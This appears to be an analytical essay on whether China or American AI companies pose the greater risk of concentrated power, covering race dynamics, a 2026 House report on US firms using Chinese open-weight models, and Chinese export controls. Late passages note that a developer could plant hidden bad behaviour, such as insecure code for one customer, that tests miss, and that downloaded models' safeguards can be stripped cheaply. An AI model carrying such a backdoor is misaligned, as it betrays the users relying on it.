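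That part of the case depends on a country being able to turn a lead in AI into military power. According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and could give whoever got there first a lasting advantage. A short lead could matter more under those conditions. If AI made research four times as fast, a country six months ahead would make two years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the same point, and it might use that time to disable the rival's weapons or computer networks. If the winner were a one-party state, people could not take the power back in an election.

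Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily", and in 2024 he proposed that a group of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. Authoritarian countries would then have to choose between becoming democracies to share the benefits and facing much stronger armies. Critics of big tech could fairly reply that this plan would also give enormous power to whichever companies supplied the democracies.

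The ranking depends on each contender's chance of gaining such a lead and its chance of abusing it. If China had a 10% chance of gaining the lead and an 80% chance of abusing it, the risk would be 8%. If an American company or the US government had a 50% chance of gaining it and a 10% chance of abusing it, the risk would be 5%. If China's chance of leading were halved, its risk would fall to 4% and the order would reverse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who agree that the Communist Party would be the worst winner can still disagree about whether it is the greatest danger.

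### How close China is

SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) summarises Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, published in April. By then the best American and Chinese models were trading places at the top of performance rankings. China led in patents, publications and robotics, while the United States had a large advantage in capital, data centres and chips.

That headline overstates China's position now. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in October 2026, said the chip controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese labs were finding ways to narrow it. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have some that are far more powerful than any they have released, so the real gap may be wider than it looks, unless Chinese labs are holding back equally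 strong ones.

A joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee makes the strongest official case that the gap between American and Chinese AI is dangerously small. The committees' chairmen write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. In September, an American lab had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months before that finding, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

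A Chinese model that matches an American one from five months ago is still behind, but that lag no longer makes it safe, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. This is a serious danger, but it gives power to criminals and small governments as well as to the Chinese Communist Party, so it isn't a very good example of concentrated power.

### Chinese models in American companies

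The House report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists the report's examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

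The chairmen compare this to Huawei. American telephone companies bought its cheap equipment for years after Congress issued a warning in 2012, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it and similar equipment. The chairmen also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "low-cost technology exports" that would make foreign customers dependent. They say federal investigators found that Chinese labs had used fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models.

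Airbnb's case shows why open weights may not give the Chinese government much control. Airbnb's copy of Qwen runs on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba can't switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded, and doesn't automatically receive the customer's data. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 help show that the government's influence depends on how a foreign company uses the model.

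| How a foreign company uses a Chinese model | Can the Chinese government cut it off? | Does the developer get the data? | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy it has already downloaded | No | Not normally | Exempt |
| Waits for the next open release | Yes, by stopping the release | Not normally | Automatic licence |
| Uses the developer's website or online service | Yes, at any time | Yes | Not covered |
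| Gets a restricted model to run abroad under a private licence | Yes, before the transfer | Not normally | Licence required |

According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), China's export restrictions apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, while open releases get automatic licences. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) said companies would get these licences almost as soon as they applied. So the government seems to want Chinese models to spread. But the Commerce Ministry's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), already requires companies to register some transfers before making them. Officials who see every application could start refusing them.

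There are two better reasons to worry. A developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, such as writing insecure code for a particular customer, and ordinary tests might miss it. Companies can also rename and adapt a model until nobody remembers where it came from, which makes it harder to find than a Huawei radio. Once someone has found the model, replacing it can take months, as the chairmen say, but unlike replacing a radio, it doesn't require sending workers up cell towers.

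Open weights weaken some American incumbents. Customers who run Qwen don't pay OpenAI or Anthropic for the same work, so Chinese labs are limiting the power of the companies that Acemoglu and Johnson fear most. Chinese labs do much less to weaken Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which can rent out the computers that run Qwen. On AI Now's theory, Chinese competition could weaken American labs and leave the owners of the infrastructure as strong as before.

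The House committees' remedies could also help the companies. Smalley reports 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. If Congress passed the ban without funding the alternatives, many customers would have to return to the American labs and pay more. The chairmen recognise this problem. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

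### What would settle the order

The clearest sign of a state race for AGI would be the Chinese government taking control of the country's best chips and giving most of them to one project. It would then be hard to argue that China only wanted better factories and hospitals. Transformer found no concerted move toward such control by early 2026. Cities build data centres and rent them to many companies, which doesn't concentrate chips in one project. Stronger evidence would be the government ordering Alibaba or Tencent to train a particular developer's models.

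A Chinese lead in AI would have to be broad and lasting to justify fearing China most. A year's lead across cyberattacks, weapons design and AI research would be enough, particularly if the Chinese army could use the models and American companies couldn't copy them. A few weeks at the top of a leaderboard would not, especially if American labs had better unreleased models. If American labs stayed a year ahead, the case for fearing China most would be much weaker, and American executives and officials would have the best chance of a decisive advantage.

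The dispute over open weights may be the easiest to settle, because the Chinese government could stop open releases at any time. If companies like Airbnb then switched to other models within a few months at little cost, Chinese officials would have gained almost no hold over them. But if the companies accepted new terms from Chinese developers because they couldn't afford to switch, the House chairmen would have been right about dependence. If an auditor found a hidden flaw in a widely used Chinese model and could show that officials had ordered it, that would be an even stronger reason to move China up the list.
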